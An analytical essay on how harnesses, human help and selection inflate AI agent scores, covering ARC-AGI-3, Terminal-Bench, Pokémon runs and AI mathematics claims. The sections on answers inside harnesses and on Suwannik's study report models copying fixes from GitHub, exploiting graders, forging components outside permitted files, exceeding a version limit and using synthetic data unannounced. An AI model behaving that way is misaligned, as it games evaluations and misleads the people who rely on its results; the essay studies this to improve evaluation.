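Even when a test excludes harnesses, a company can prepare a model for it by generating large numbers of similar puzzles and training the model on them. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in the grid to ARC's colors, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or given the color code.

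### The Duke harness on unfamiliar games

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize paid researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen, and compared the results with the same model's results without a harness.

A team at Duke University built one of the harnesses, which let the model write Python code to search its earlier moves. With it, a model solved all three of the original games in about as many moves as people take. The team titled its write-up *Hill-climbing ARC-AGI-3*, after the method of making small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score.

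*ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the wider test, both for Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read that game's grids as text and reply with valid moves, so the format can't explain its score of zero without the harness, as the technical report also concludes. The report further concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games. TR87 is evidence against this if the researchers had seen only the three original games, because it was then as new to them as BP35, and the harness carried over to it almost perfectly. The gain from the harness was very uneven across the two games.

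The two games can't be used to estimate the average gain, because ARC Prize picked them as an illustration. Even if it had picked them at random, success on one of two would be compatible with a harness that helps on anywhere from about 1% to 99% of games. The zero in BP35 also has several possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may have been unable to work out the rules, the harness may have made the wrong information easy to find, or the model may have run out of moves. An agent that nearly completes the first level scores zero, the same as one that presses keys at random.

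In July the Duke team published results for a successor, PRO-LONG, on all 25 public games. PRO-LONG keeps a log of every move and grid. Fox and colleagues compared it with the same coding agent without the log, and found that the log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points for three models. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

The gains from the log again varied by game. GPT-5.5 did well on sb26 and cd82 with or without the log, because the current grid already shows most of what a player needs to know. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the log raised the model's average score over five runs from 34.2% to 100%.

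BP35 is at least partly solvable. Claude Fable 5, using PRO-LONG with up to 2,000 moves per game, averaged 97.4%, counting the better of up to two runs. A zero on any one of the 25 games would have limited the average to 96%, so Fable 5 must have scored at least a third of the available credit in BP35, which alone cost $298. The original zero, which Opus 4.6 scored in two particular set-ups, therefore doesn't show that the game is out of reach for models in general.

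By this time the researchers could play all 25 games, so these are not scores on held-out tasks. One sign that PRO-LONG is fairly general anyway is its short prompt. It has about 30 lines, while a rival harness's prompt has roughly 600, including instructions to build and maintain a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5, the rival scored 45.1% in its single run, while PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% over five runs, with a margin of 3.5 points, and used 5.8 times fewer tokens. The extra 570 lines of human strategy therefore added little, if anything, to the score.

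The other is a trial in a different domain. Fox and colleagues also used PRO-LONG for NetHack, letting GPT-5.6 play five games in a row while keeping its log. The best progress score in each series averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. The advantage was small in the first game of a series, when the log held nothing from earlier games. The trial is close to holding out a whole domain, although the team chose the second domain itself.

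Stronger models now need less of this help, as GPT-6 Astra's results in ARC Prize's two general harnesses show.

### Choosing the best of twenty

A score can rise through tuning even if nobody writes down a single fact about the tasks. Suppose an engineer tries twenty harnesses on the same 100 tasks and publishes the best result. Suppose also that the harnesses are equally good, and that with any of them the model has an independent 50% chance of solving each task. The scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of

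√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

There is also a 44% chance that the best score will be 60% or more. The engineer would probably believe that the winning harness was better than the others and could no doubt think of a reason.

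The expected best score rises with the number of harnesses tried and falls with the number of tasks. It is about 63% with 100 harnesses, and about 54% with 20 harnesses and 500 tasks. Software that generates and tests harnesses automatically can try far more variants than an engineer would.

Assuming an independent 50% chance on every task is unrealistic, because some tasks are easy for a model in almost any harness and others are nearly hopeless. If the model has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation falls to 3 points and the expected best score among twenty harnesses falls to about 56%. So 59% is toward the high end for the best of twenty equally good harnesses.

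Most engineers adjust one harness repeatedly instead of writing twenty, but the same thing happens. Under the original assumptions, a change that makes no difference will seem to raise the score by five points or more about a quarter of the time. An engineer who keeps every change that seems to help will therefore keep some useless ones. Engineers who read the failed runs between changes also learn about the tasks, so their changes can raise the score through that knowledge as well as by luck.

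Held-out tasks remove the gain that came from luck. The engineer picks the best harness using the first 100 tasks, then runs it once, unchanged, on 100 new ones. If the twenty harnesses were equally good, the expected score on the new tasks is 50%, whatever the winner scored before. The result will still vary by about five points either way, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Real improvements still show up on new tasks. Suppose the twenty harnesses really do differ, and their true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. True differences and luck then contribute equally to the spread of scores. On average, the winner would score about 63% on the tasks used to choose it and about 57% on new ones. The real gain is nearly seven points, about half the thirteen measured on the original tasks.

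The engineer has to choose a harness before running anything on the new tasks. If the engineer runs all twenty harnesses on them and reports the highest score, that score will be inflated to 59% again. Even using the new tasks to choose between two versions inflates the score a little. A held-out set therefore becomes less reliable as people use it to make decisions, so organizers have good reason to keep the tasks private and limit submissions.

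Results from the June contest are consistent with this. The organizers ranked entries on hidden games, and Faisal reports that the third-placed contestant told them that checks on the public games had been an unreliable guide to the leaderboard. That entry could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but this feature was switched off entirely in its best run. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that its handmade tools made its model play worse, and that letting the model improvise worked better. These are contestants' remarks about small open-weight models, and no published comparisons support them. But the contestants were competing for a prize, so they had good reason to keep any tool that helped.

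### Answers inside the harness

In 2026 auditors found harnesses that supplied answers outright. The clearest cases come from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical command-line tasks and lets outside developers submit their own agents to a public leaderboard.

On March 30 the top entry on the leaderboard for version 2.0 had a score of 81.8%. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) examined 364 of the entry's transcripts with software that groups similar runs and has an AI agent search the groups for misconduct. It found that the harness was giving the model a file of instructions, which clearly contained the exact answer to two tasks. For one of these tasks, the file included a note that an earlier run had failed by naming the wrong AI model, along with the right name. The agent copied that name into its answer, then checked it by searching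 for it in the same file.

To estimate the effect, Stein and colleagues took every run whose transcript referred to the file and substituted the result of the next-best entry that used the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to fourteenth. This probably overstates the effect of the answers, because the file may have held legitimate notes in many of those runs and the substitute entry may have been weaker for other reasons.

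Terminal-Bench's organizers describe the same entry somewhat differently. They say the agent starts each task by compiling the instruction file, and that in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Stein and colleagues accuse the developers of covertly supplying the answers. The complete files are not public, so it is hard to tell how much of this the developers intended. Their intent makes little difference to the score, because the model was copying an answer either way.

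The organizers also reported that one developer had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. That developer later apologized in public. Another had uploaded each task's test folder while setting up the agent, and said this was an accidental leftover from the company's own testing system. The organizers removed both entries and invited the second developer to resubmit.

Some violations affect scores much less than these. In an earlier incident, Terminal-Bench (2025) removed an entry that had changed the time limits on tasks. Its developer reran the agent under the correct limits, and it returned to first place.

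Terminal-Bench now requires a full transcript of every successful run, and an AI judge reads them all. A run scores zero if the model exploited a loophole, such as by finding the solution online. The organizers take down the whole submission if the developer altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific information. By the summer, the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 had a filter for verified entries, and general coding products from OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places.

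Read literally, the ban on task-specific information would cover even STeP's rule about profile addresses, which Kapoor and colleagues regarded as a sensible design for a different purpose. The ban would also be difficult to apply to an engineer who read fifty failed runs and then added "make sure the server is still running before you finish", because that advice came from the test tasks but is good for any server. Transcripts also can't reveal whether a developer tried twenty harnesses and submitted only one.

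Models also find answers without help from developers. CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, calls this *solution contamination* and separates it from *grader gaming*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. It estimated that at least 0.3% of the runs in its logs of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, succeeded through solution contamination. Stein and colleagues found some form of cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. The two figures cover different runs, but the gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on how thoroughly auditors search.

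The problem was far larger on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied human-written fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The model could evidently do about two-thirds of the tasks without copying, so a copied answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. But the other 114 tasks added nearly 16 percentage points to its score on the 731-task benchmark.

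Dan and colleagues responded by changing the test conditions. During a run, the agent can now reach only the model over the network. After the run, the evaluators copy the agent's changes into a fresh container and grade them there. The fresh container was necessary because some agents that couldn't download a software component had forged one outside the files they were meant to edit.

### What a specialized score supports

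STeP was meant to create reusable procedures for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and its design makes sense for that purpose. Its developers could fairly answer that they weren't trying to build a general web agent. Many businesses want the same thing. An online shop that needs an agent to process refunds knows what the task involves and controls its own website. Giving the agent a fixed address is quicker than having a model search for the right page, and probably more reliable, and the shop can update the rule whenever it changes the site.

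In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also calls research on specialized harnesses economically valuable, and predicts that the most general ideas from it will end up inside the models. Its example is *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a person asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Outside researchers first applied this technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

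Whether a specialized score is misleading depends on what people claim it shows. STeP's result shows that this agent completed about a third of WebArena's tasks on these copies of six websites. Claiming that it can do the same jobs on the live sites requires results from versions with changed layouts, and claiming that it can use the web in general requires results from unfamiliar sites. A claim about the model requires a run without the rules, since the score doesn't show how many tasks the model would have completed by working out how to navigate the sites itself.

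A company choosing an agent can avoid much of this by testing it on tasks from the company's own work that the seller hasn't seen. The company should also ask who will maintain the rules. STeP's developers had to write each rule only once for WebArena, but on a live website someone has to notice when a rule stops working and replace it.

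## Help given while the agent is running

*Live intervention* is help that someone gives an agent while it is running. For example, if someone replaces a broken rule halfway through a job and the agent then finishes, the agent did not get that result alone.

The simplest form of help is a hint, where a person points out something the agent has missed. For example, a mathematician might steer a model away from a hopeless approach to a proof. A person can also restart a run that is going badly, sometimes letting the agent keep its notes. In a mid-run repair, a person changes the prompt, tools or memory while the agent keeps its progress. In a rescue, a person gets the agent out of a dead end directly, for example by closing a frozen program.

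Approvals can change the result a great deal, even though the reviewer only says yes or no to actions the agent proposes. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of 50 steps. Without review, it will finish about 36% of its runs. If a reviewer catches four out of five of those mistakes and the agent then corrects them, it will finish about 82%, although the model is no more accurate.

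### Why one hint can matter so much

Many long tasks have a few places where an agent either finds the way forward or gets stuck. Suppose a game has 30 obstacles, and a model has a 5% chance of getting past one of them and a 99% chance of getting past each of the others. It will finish about 3.7% of its runs. Halving its failure rate at the 29 easier obstacles raises the completion rate to only 4.3%, while one hint that makes the hard obstacle as easy as the others raises it to 74%.

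Claude Opus 4.5's attempt at Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for the Game Boy, was similarly uneven. Julian Bradshaw and an anonymous co-author (2026) report in *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* that the model took 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co. and then spent just over 50,000 steps inside. It needed a key card lying on the floor, but it usually ignored objects on the floor and sometimes mistook the card for an unimportant character. Later it spent 112,000 steps in a mansion, where it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers.

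Playing 10% more efficiently up to Silph Co. would have saved 2,900 steps, while a person typing "the key card is on the floor" might have saved most of the 50,000 steps. The model picked up the card by itself after several weeks.

Restarting a run can also raise the score, because it gives the model another chance to get past the point where it got stuck. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes a promising run by an earlier Claude model that ended in an endless loop because the model failed to work out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. If evaluators restart after a run like that and publish only the later one, they are reporting the better of two attempts.

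### What the Claude and Gemini harnesses supplied

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red in early 2025. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, soon started a similar stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game. Gemini finished Blue in May 2025, a year before any Claude model finished Red, but that doesn't by itself show that Gemini was the better player.

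Gemini and Claude played with different help. Zhang described the Gemini harness on the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The Claude harness is known from its public starter code and from people who followed the stream.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with coordinates and colors marking where the character can walk, plus text from the game's memory | Screenshot with a grid, plus text from the game's memory |
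| Map | No running map | A text map that fills in as Gemini explores |
| Navigation | A tool that walks to a chosen spot on the screen | No automatic tool; Gemini plans a path itself or asks a second copy of Gemini to plan one |
| Memory | Summaries and a set of notes that Claude edits | A summary about every 100 actions |
| Helpers | A second copy of Claude that criticizes its play | A critic every 25 turns, a pathfinder and a boulder-puzzle specialist |

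Zhang defended the map by arguing that people build a mental map as they play, and that models couldn't yet do this. That is a reasonable argument for some kind of memory, but the harness read map details from the game's own data, so the map could be right even where Gemini had misread the screen. The map therefore gave Gemini more help than GPT-5.6 Sol got on ARC-AGI-3 from OpenAI's memory settings, which only returned text that Sol had written.

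The critic's advice included a "walkthrough" of what to do next, but Gemini wrote it from what it had learned in training, and it was often wrong. Zhang considered giving the model an outside walkthrough but decided that would be unfair. Less is known about the advice in Claude's harness. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of that project, the stream apparently never showed the system prompt, which Anthropic described as mostly tips on using the tools.

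Zhang asked viewers not to treat the two streams as a benchmark.

### What changed during Gemini's first run

Zhang was still building the harness while Gemini played. In April, after Gemini got stuck in a maze in the Rocket Hideout, Zhang added the pathfinder. This is a separate call to Gemini that plans a route by reasoning through a search method, such as checking every square one step away, then two steps away, until it reaches the goal. Zhang added the boulder specialist for Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game. Gemini could sometimes solve the boulder puzzles without it, but was more reliable with it.

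Zhang wrote on the project's page that these interventions improved Gemini's general reasoning and, with one exception, were never specific hints. The exception was telling Gemini that it had to talk to a gang member twice to get the key to an elevator. Zhang regarded this as a bug in the game, which its makers fixed in a later version. Human players of Blue faced the same bug, though, and no player can use the elevator without the key.

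One viewer said that Zhang also told Gemini to stay on a particular floor of the hideout and solve its maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway. It is debatable whether this instruction counts as a second specific hint. The instruction had no obvious benefit, but an evaluator would still want to know about it.

The new tools probably mattered more than either instruction. The boulder specialist contained no solutions, but Zhang built it for a type of puzzle that Gemini was about to face in the game, so it was task-specific tuning as well as a live repair. Gemini also kept all its progress from before the repair, so the run doesn't show how either version of the harness would have done from the beginning. In Continual Harness, a later system, the model makes such repairs itself.

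Zhang then set stricter rules for a second run. Gemini would start with its memory wiped, and the prompts and tools would stay the same. Zhang would intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, which Zhang said might take weeks to determine. In that case, Zhang would fix the problem and restart the run from the beginning. The run began on May 17, 2025. Zhang restarted it five days later, with minor improvements to the harness, so that viewers could watch it alongside a new run by Claude 4.

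These rules deal well with live help, because no repair could rescue a run already under way. But later runs still drew on what Zhang learned from the first, since the pathfinder and the boulder specialist were there from the start. A reader would also need to know how many runs Zhang abandoned before one succeeded.

Later accounts can easily leave out the difference between the runs. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) state in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that Gemini completed Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, but they don't say which run took that long.

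### Three models in nearly the same harness

An anonymous researcher tried to make a fairer comparison in the spring of 2025 and described it in *Research Notes*. The researcher used Hershey's basic public harness to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red. All three models received the same game information, but its format had to differ. Claude worked well with several separate pieces of text, while Gemini needed them joined together to notice the screenshot consistently. o3 often overlooked information in a tool's output, so the researcher moved that information to a follow-up message.

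All three models often misread the screen. In the opening room, they often mistook a bed or a plant for the staircase, walked to it, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real one. The researcher added colored squares to show where the character could walk, and told the models that building doors are usually at the bottom. The researcher also had to tell them to trust the location given by the game, because they would otherwise misidentify the city they were in. In a forest maze, Claude did noticeably better after the researcher mentioned "depth-first search", a programming term for following one path to its end before trying another.

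No model clearly won. o3 had the best opening, but it would stick with a mistake for hundreds of actions, and once spent about 800 actions and $100 on a building it had misidentified. Claude was better at noticing its mistakes, but its vision was worse. Gemini may have gone further than Claude in the public streams just because it could recognize a tree that the player has to cut down, although the researcher hadn't tested this.

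The researcher kept changing the harness and did not complete the game with any of the models, so these results can't be used to rank them. But the results make it hard to credit Gemini's lead in the streams to the model alone. Cost was one obstacle to a better test. Every 2,000 steps cost about $30, and the researcher expected to spend about $1,500 just to get through an early cave.

Karten and colleagues later shortened the task, running five models in one harness on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, a boss the player must defeat to earn a badge. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Because Sonnet's time varied threefold in the same harness, a single run of each model could be very misleading.

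They also reported that models made almost no progress without a harness, and concluded that a harness was necessary for any progress. Newer models have changed how much a harness has to contain.

### FireRed from screenshots

By 2026 developers were removing help. According to Bradshaw's post, Gemini beat Pokémon Blue around March with no map, no ready-made pathfinder and no specialist agent for boulder puzzles, though it could write its own pathfinding programs. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May. By then Hershey had removed Claude's critic and some general advice, but added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving pictures.

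The previous model, Opus 4.6, had been stuck in Victory Road for months because it didn't recognize the switches it had to push boulders onto. The zoom tool looks like a response to that problem, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it, which suggests the better model mattered more than the new tool. Opus 4.7's step count is harder to compare with those of earlier models because the harness now allowed more button presses per step.

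In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots. The harness gave it no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed, but mentioned this only in passing as an example of what the model could do. This is evidence that Sol finished the game, but not that it used only screenshots.

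Fable 5's result shows that a language model can finish a game like this without software that reads the screen and finds the way for it, which was the main thing in doubt in 2025. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done the same a year earlier, which seems unlikely given how badly models then read the screen.

Qingze Hu (2026) pointed out in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts for that run. Anthropic also didn't say whether anyone had restarted it or stepped in.

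Hu built a similar harness of about 800 lines. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could act in the game only by pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the conversation with the model's own summary of it. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, for $65.40, in a single uninterrupted session. Hu concluded that finishing the game now depended only on budget. One badge is weak support for that, because earlier models had got stuck much later in the story, but Anthropic's full playthrough makes it plausible.

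Hu also found evidence in the model's reasoning that it was getting help from its memory of Pokémon. 141 turns before the game mentioned "Oak's Parcel", Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect the item, even though Hu's prompt had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. When Hu ran the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region, the model failed to get across the first route in 763 turns, even with restarts.

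Hu attributes the difference to how well the model remembered each game. The Crystal test is rough, since the route itself may be harder for a model to see, but the note about the parcel is strong evidence that Fable 5 was partly following a story it already knew. So even a run without live help can be a poor measure of how the model would handle an unfamiliar game.

### Agents that normally have help

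A company could fairly object that keeping people out of a test makes it unrealistic, because employees who use an agent at work will notice when it is going wrong and correct it. If the agent fails alone but succeeds after one short correction, a score of zero understates how useful it is.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of 60 agents in production or pilot use for which they had an answer, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% fewer than five. The teams had often designed them that way. One agent suggests fixes for faults in a live computer system, and an engineer decides whether to apply them. Pan and colleagues think such arrangements may last, because they make agents more reliable and easier to control.

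The survey dates from 2025, and the researchers found respondents largely through their professional networks, so the percentages may not describe agents in general, especially now that models can work alone for longer. The survey also doesn't show how much human intervention improved the results. An employee who clicks "approve" after five steps and one who rewrites the agent's plan would both count as intervening. If teams keep people involved because their agents are unreliable, they still need to know how unreliable the agents are on their own.

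It is best to test the agent both alone and with the kind of help it will have at work. Suppose a support agent resolves 60 of 100 customer requests by itself, and 90 when an employee spends two minutes helping with each. The employee working alone resolves 95, but needs ten minutes for each request. Using the agent with the employee's help would therefore save the company 800 minutes of the employee's time and resolve five fewer requests, which may be a good trade. The company can work this out only if it also measures how many requests the employee resolves alone and how long the employee spends in each case.

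The company should also find out how many requests the employee can resolve in two minutes without the agent. If the answer is 85, the agent contributes very little.

The helpers in the test should resemble the people who will use the agent. Zhang had written Gemini's harness, knew the game and could change the software during a run. A customer usually can't do any of that. A test in which the agent's developers help therefore measures what the agent can do with expert support, and may greatly overstate what it will do with a typical user.

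### What an intervention log must record

Whoever runs a test with people at hand should log every intervention, including approvals, restarts and hints that didn't work. Each entry needs four things. Here is what one might look like for Gemini's elevator key, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Step 41,200, with the date and the versions of the model and harness |
| Trigger | The agent talked to the gang member once, left, and made no progress for 900 steps |
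| Content | "Talk to the gang member again" |
| Would the run have failed without it? | None of ten copies got the key within 2,000 further steps |

Recording when help was given makes it possible to tell how far the agent got alone and which results came after the help. The record should also include the exact words or code change, because "improved the prompt" could mean anything from correcting a typo to giving the agent a solution.

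The trigger for a message matters because even its timing can reveal information. If an operator asks "Are you sure?" only when the agent is wrong, the question signals that the agent should change its answer. Asking the same question after every tenth step would reveal much less.

The hardest entry to fill in is whether the run would have failed without help. In a game, the evaluator can save the position just before the intervention, then run several unaided copies from that point. At the 2025 price of $30 per 2,000 steps, ten copies of 2,000 steps each would cost about $300. Even if all ten fail, the agent's true chance of success could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The entry also has to include the step limit. An observer who gave up on Opus 4.5 after 10,000 steps in Silph Co. would have recorded a failure, but the model eventually found the card.

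Evaluators often can't make such copies outside a game, for example when an agent has already emailed a customer. In those cases, they should enter "unknown" and count the run as assisted.

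## Human steering and selection in research and mathematics

A Pokémon game has an agreed goal and shows when a player has reached it, but in research somebody has to decide which problem is worth attempting and, afterwards, whether the answer is right, new and worth publishing. People can therefore shape a result before an agent starts and after it stops, and an intervention log that covers only the run would miss both kinds of influence.

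Suppose a mathematician uses an agent to study how heat flows through a layered material. The mathematician picks one question out of a dozen because it looks within reach, and suggests a method that worked on a similar one. Two days later the agent is stuck on a side result, so the mathematician tells it to find a way around it. The agent then writes a proof with a gap, and the mathematician spots the gap and sends the proof back. The project produces four theorems, and the mathematician publishes the one that seems new. The mathematician could accurately report in the paper that an AI wrote the proof, without mentioning any of these interventions.

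*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes a collaboration between people and an AI in homogenization theory, which replaces a material's fine structure with an average. It lists several ways they interacted, including breaking up the problem, supervising the steps, correcting errors and keeping track of cited theorems. The paper also held that fully autonomous proofs were impossible because models made things up and were overconfident.

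*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, produced the entire mathematical content of a research paper without human intervention. The agent calculated a family of constants called eigenweights, but the research team had chosen the question.

Some developers don't aim to remove people from the process. Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a workspace in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks and the user redirects the research as it develops. A theorem produced this way may be excellent, but it would be poor evidence of what the model can do alone.

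### Three successes out of 3 and out of 300

Suppose two companies each announce that their AI has proved three open conjectures. One company's AI attempted 3 conjectures and the other's attempted 300, all of similar difficulty, but readers can't tell this from the announcements.

| | 3 out of 3 | 3 out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 100% | 1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 29% to 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
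| Hours of expert reading per success, at one hour per draft | 1 | 100 |

Three attempts are too few to estimate the first AI's success rate precisely, but it is clearly much higher than the second's. A mathematician with a new conjecture of the same kind would have good reason to try the first AI and should expect the second to fail.

Errors in checking make the difference larger. Suppose the experts wrongly approve 1% of faulty proofs. The first company had no faulty proofs to check, but the second had 297, so its experts would approve about three of them and the company would announce six theorems, half of them wrong.

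A computer proof checker nearly eliminates that problem, and it also removes human judgment from the selection. If an agent writes 300 proofs, the checker can pick out the three valid ones. Kapoor and colleagues' software could similarly use example tests to decide which attempt to keep. The number of attempts still affects the cost and how well the agent can be expected to do on the next problem.

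Google DeepMind ran its AI agent Aletheia on 700 of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems that a public database listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the project addressed 13 of them. Aletheia autonomously found seemingly new solutions to five, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

Five out of 700 is 0.7%, and reaching those five also took a good deal of human work. An AI verifier first narrowed down the candidates, and then people judged whether they were correct and new. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions people graded, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question in the sense its author intended. A technically correct solution can still be worthless if, for instance, loose wording in the database makes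 the problem trivial.

The low rate doesn't show that Aletheia was bad at mathematics, because many of the 700 problems had resisted people for decades, and a human expert who tried them all would also fail at nearly all of them. But "AI solves five Erdős problems" leaves out that Google DeepMind could search a long list for the few problems that suited its system, which a mathematician who needs an answer to one particular problem can't do.

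The best-known "AI scientist" result raises the same difficulty. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana AI's staff had picked the three from a larger number that the system had written, so the success rate of one in three reflects both the system's ability and the staff's selection of its best work. The abstract of the company's paper, *The AI Scientist-v2*, gives the number submitted but not the number discarded. If the system had written thirty papers, there would be one known success in thirty, although reviewers might have accepted some of the 27 that were not submitted.

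### Eleven improved algorithms

*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, April 2026), a small study, describes in more detail what people do around an agent. It used Anthropic's Claude Code to improve eleven published algorithms, in fields ranging from image segmentation to molecular simulation. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within a working day.

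Suwannik chose the fields. For ten of the eleven experiments, ChatGPT's research tool then looked for a paper with public data and code that could run on at least two datasets within 30 seconds. The other paper came from a student seminar. Claude Code had to reproduce each paper's result, choose a measure and dataset with "clear potential for improvement", and try up to twenty new versions, stopping as soon as one beat the published result.

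These conditions are unusually favorable for an agent, because it gets quick feedback and a clear target and can choose where to compete. The eleven successes are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Code could improve a randomly chosen algorithm on a measure that its users cared about. In some experiments, the new version did better on the chosen measure but worse on another.

Stopping at the first success also favors lucky results, much as publishing the best of twenty harnesses does. If none of twenty new versions were better, but each had an independent 10% chance of appearing better because of noise, at least one would appear better about 88% of the time. Noise can't explain the largest gains, such as a program that ran 193 times faster and an image-segmentation method that found the best possible solution more than 1,000 times faster. But Suwannik notes that the agent sometimes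 stopped after a marginal improvement, and those cases need repeated tests.

Most of the interventions concerned what the agent was measuring. It sometimes began with a small dataset, and Suwannik told it to replace the dataset because he judged it unreliable. The agent also misidentified dataset files, and in one case used synthetic data, without warning that anything might need checking. In at least two experiments, an ambiguous prompt led it to pursue the wrong target. For example, if a paper's own method did worse than an older one in the same table, it could be unclear which one the agent had to beat.

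Other help was more routine. Suwannik supplied access keys for an online service, approved requests to run programs, and switched to a stronger Claude model when the first reached its usage limit. In most experiments the agent needed no suggestions about technical direction, and it came up with some of the best ideas itself, such as splitting one problem into independent segments to solve it exactly.

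Suwannik concludes that switching datasets, questioning baselines and catching wrong files "all produced better and more defensible outcomes". That is plausible, because a speedup measured on the wrong file is useless. However, the study has no parallel runs without the interventions, so it can't show how much each one changed the results. An intervention may also have lowered a reported score while making it more accurate, as would happen if a person moved an agent from a tiny dataset to a proper one and its claimed gain fell from 40% to 10%.

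Suwannik accepted Claude Code's reported results without auditing the programs line by line or running them outside Claude Code, and didn't search the literature to see whether the improvements were new. In network security, Claude Code more than doubled a defense's success rate, but it used 50 test networks instead of 200 and a simplified simulation it had built because the original was proprietary. In graph machine learning, it ignored the limit of 20 versions and continued to 38 before it succeeded. These limits make the study better evidence of where an agent needs supervision than of how large the eleven improvements were.

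### First Proof

Mathematicians can keep AI companies from choosing the problems by setting the problems themselves. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that came up in its authors' research. The eleven authors knew the answers but had never posted them, and kept them encrypted until February 13. An AI therefore couldn't look up a solution, and a company couldn't pick the ten easiest questions from a list of 700.

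*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that anyone could work on the problems for a week, and that the organizers neither set rules about human help nor graded the answers. Entrants could choose whether to disclose how much a person had helped.

In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI disclosed quite a lot about how its staff helped an unreleased model, which it says it ran with limited human supervision. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI was initially confident in a sixth answer but withdrew that judgment, and thought at least five of the ten were probably correct.

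The suggestion to retry a strategy is the hardest of these to assess. The strategy was the model's own idea, but a person who says "try that again" has read several attempts and judged which one is worth pursuing. In a long proof, that judgment can save most of the work. A second prompt that asks for more detail in step 4 can also reveal that an expert doubts that step.

Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026). Its harness has separate components to generate, verify and revise a proof, so the software triggered corrections that a person might otherwise have requested. Google DeepMind described the run as autonomous and published the prompts and outputs. OpenAI's total was five, with more human help. The totals are weak evidence of which company had the better model because they are almost equal and the amount of human help differed. Google DeepMind's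 result is better evidence than OpenAI's of what an AI system could do without a mathematician's help.

The organizers made the second batch a formal benchmark, which they tested and graded between March and June. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes ten new problems on which the organizers evaluated four AI systems under controlled conditions. All the models were publicly available by May 28, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and exposition. These rules prevent a company from secretly fixing a proof or submitting the best of an unknown number of attempts. The results still apply only to models in particular harnesses, and the essay describes the project as a test of both.

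### The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes

By the autumn, AI systems had solved far more famous problems than those in First Proof, and people disagreed about whom to credit.

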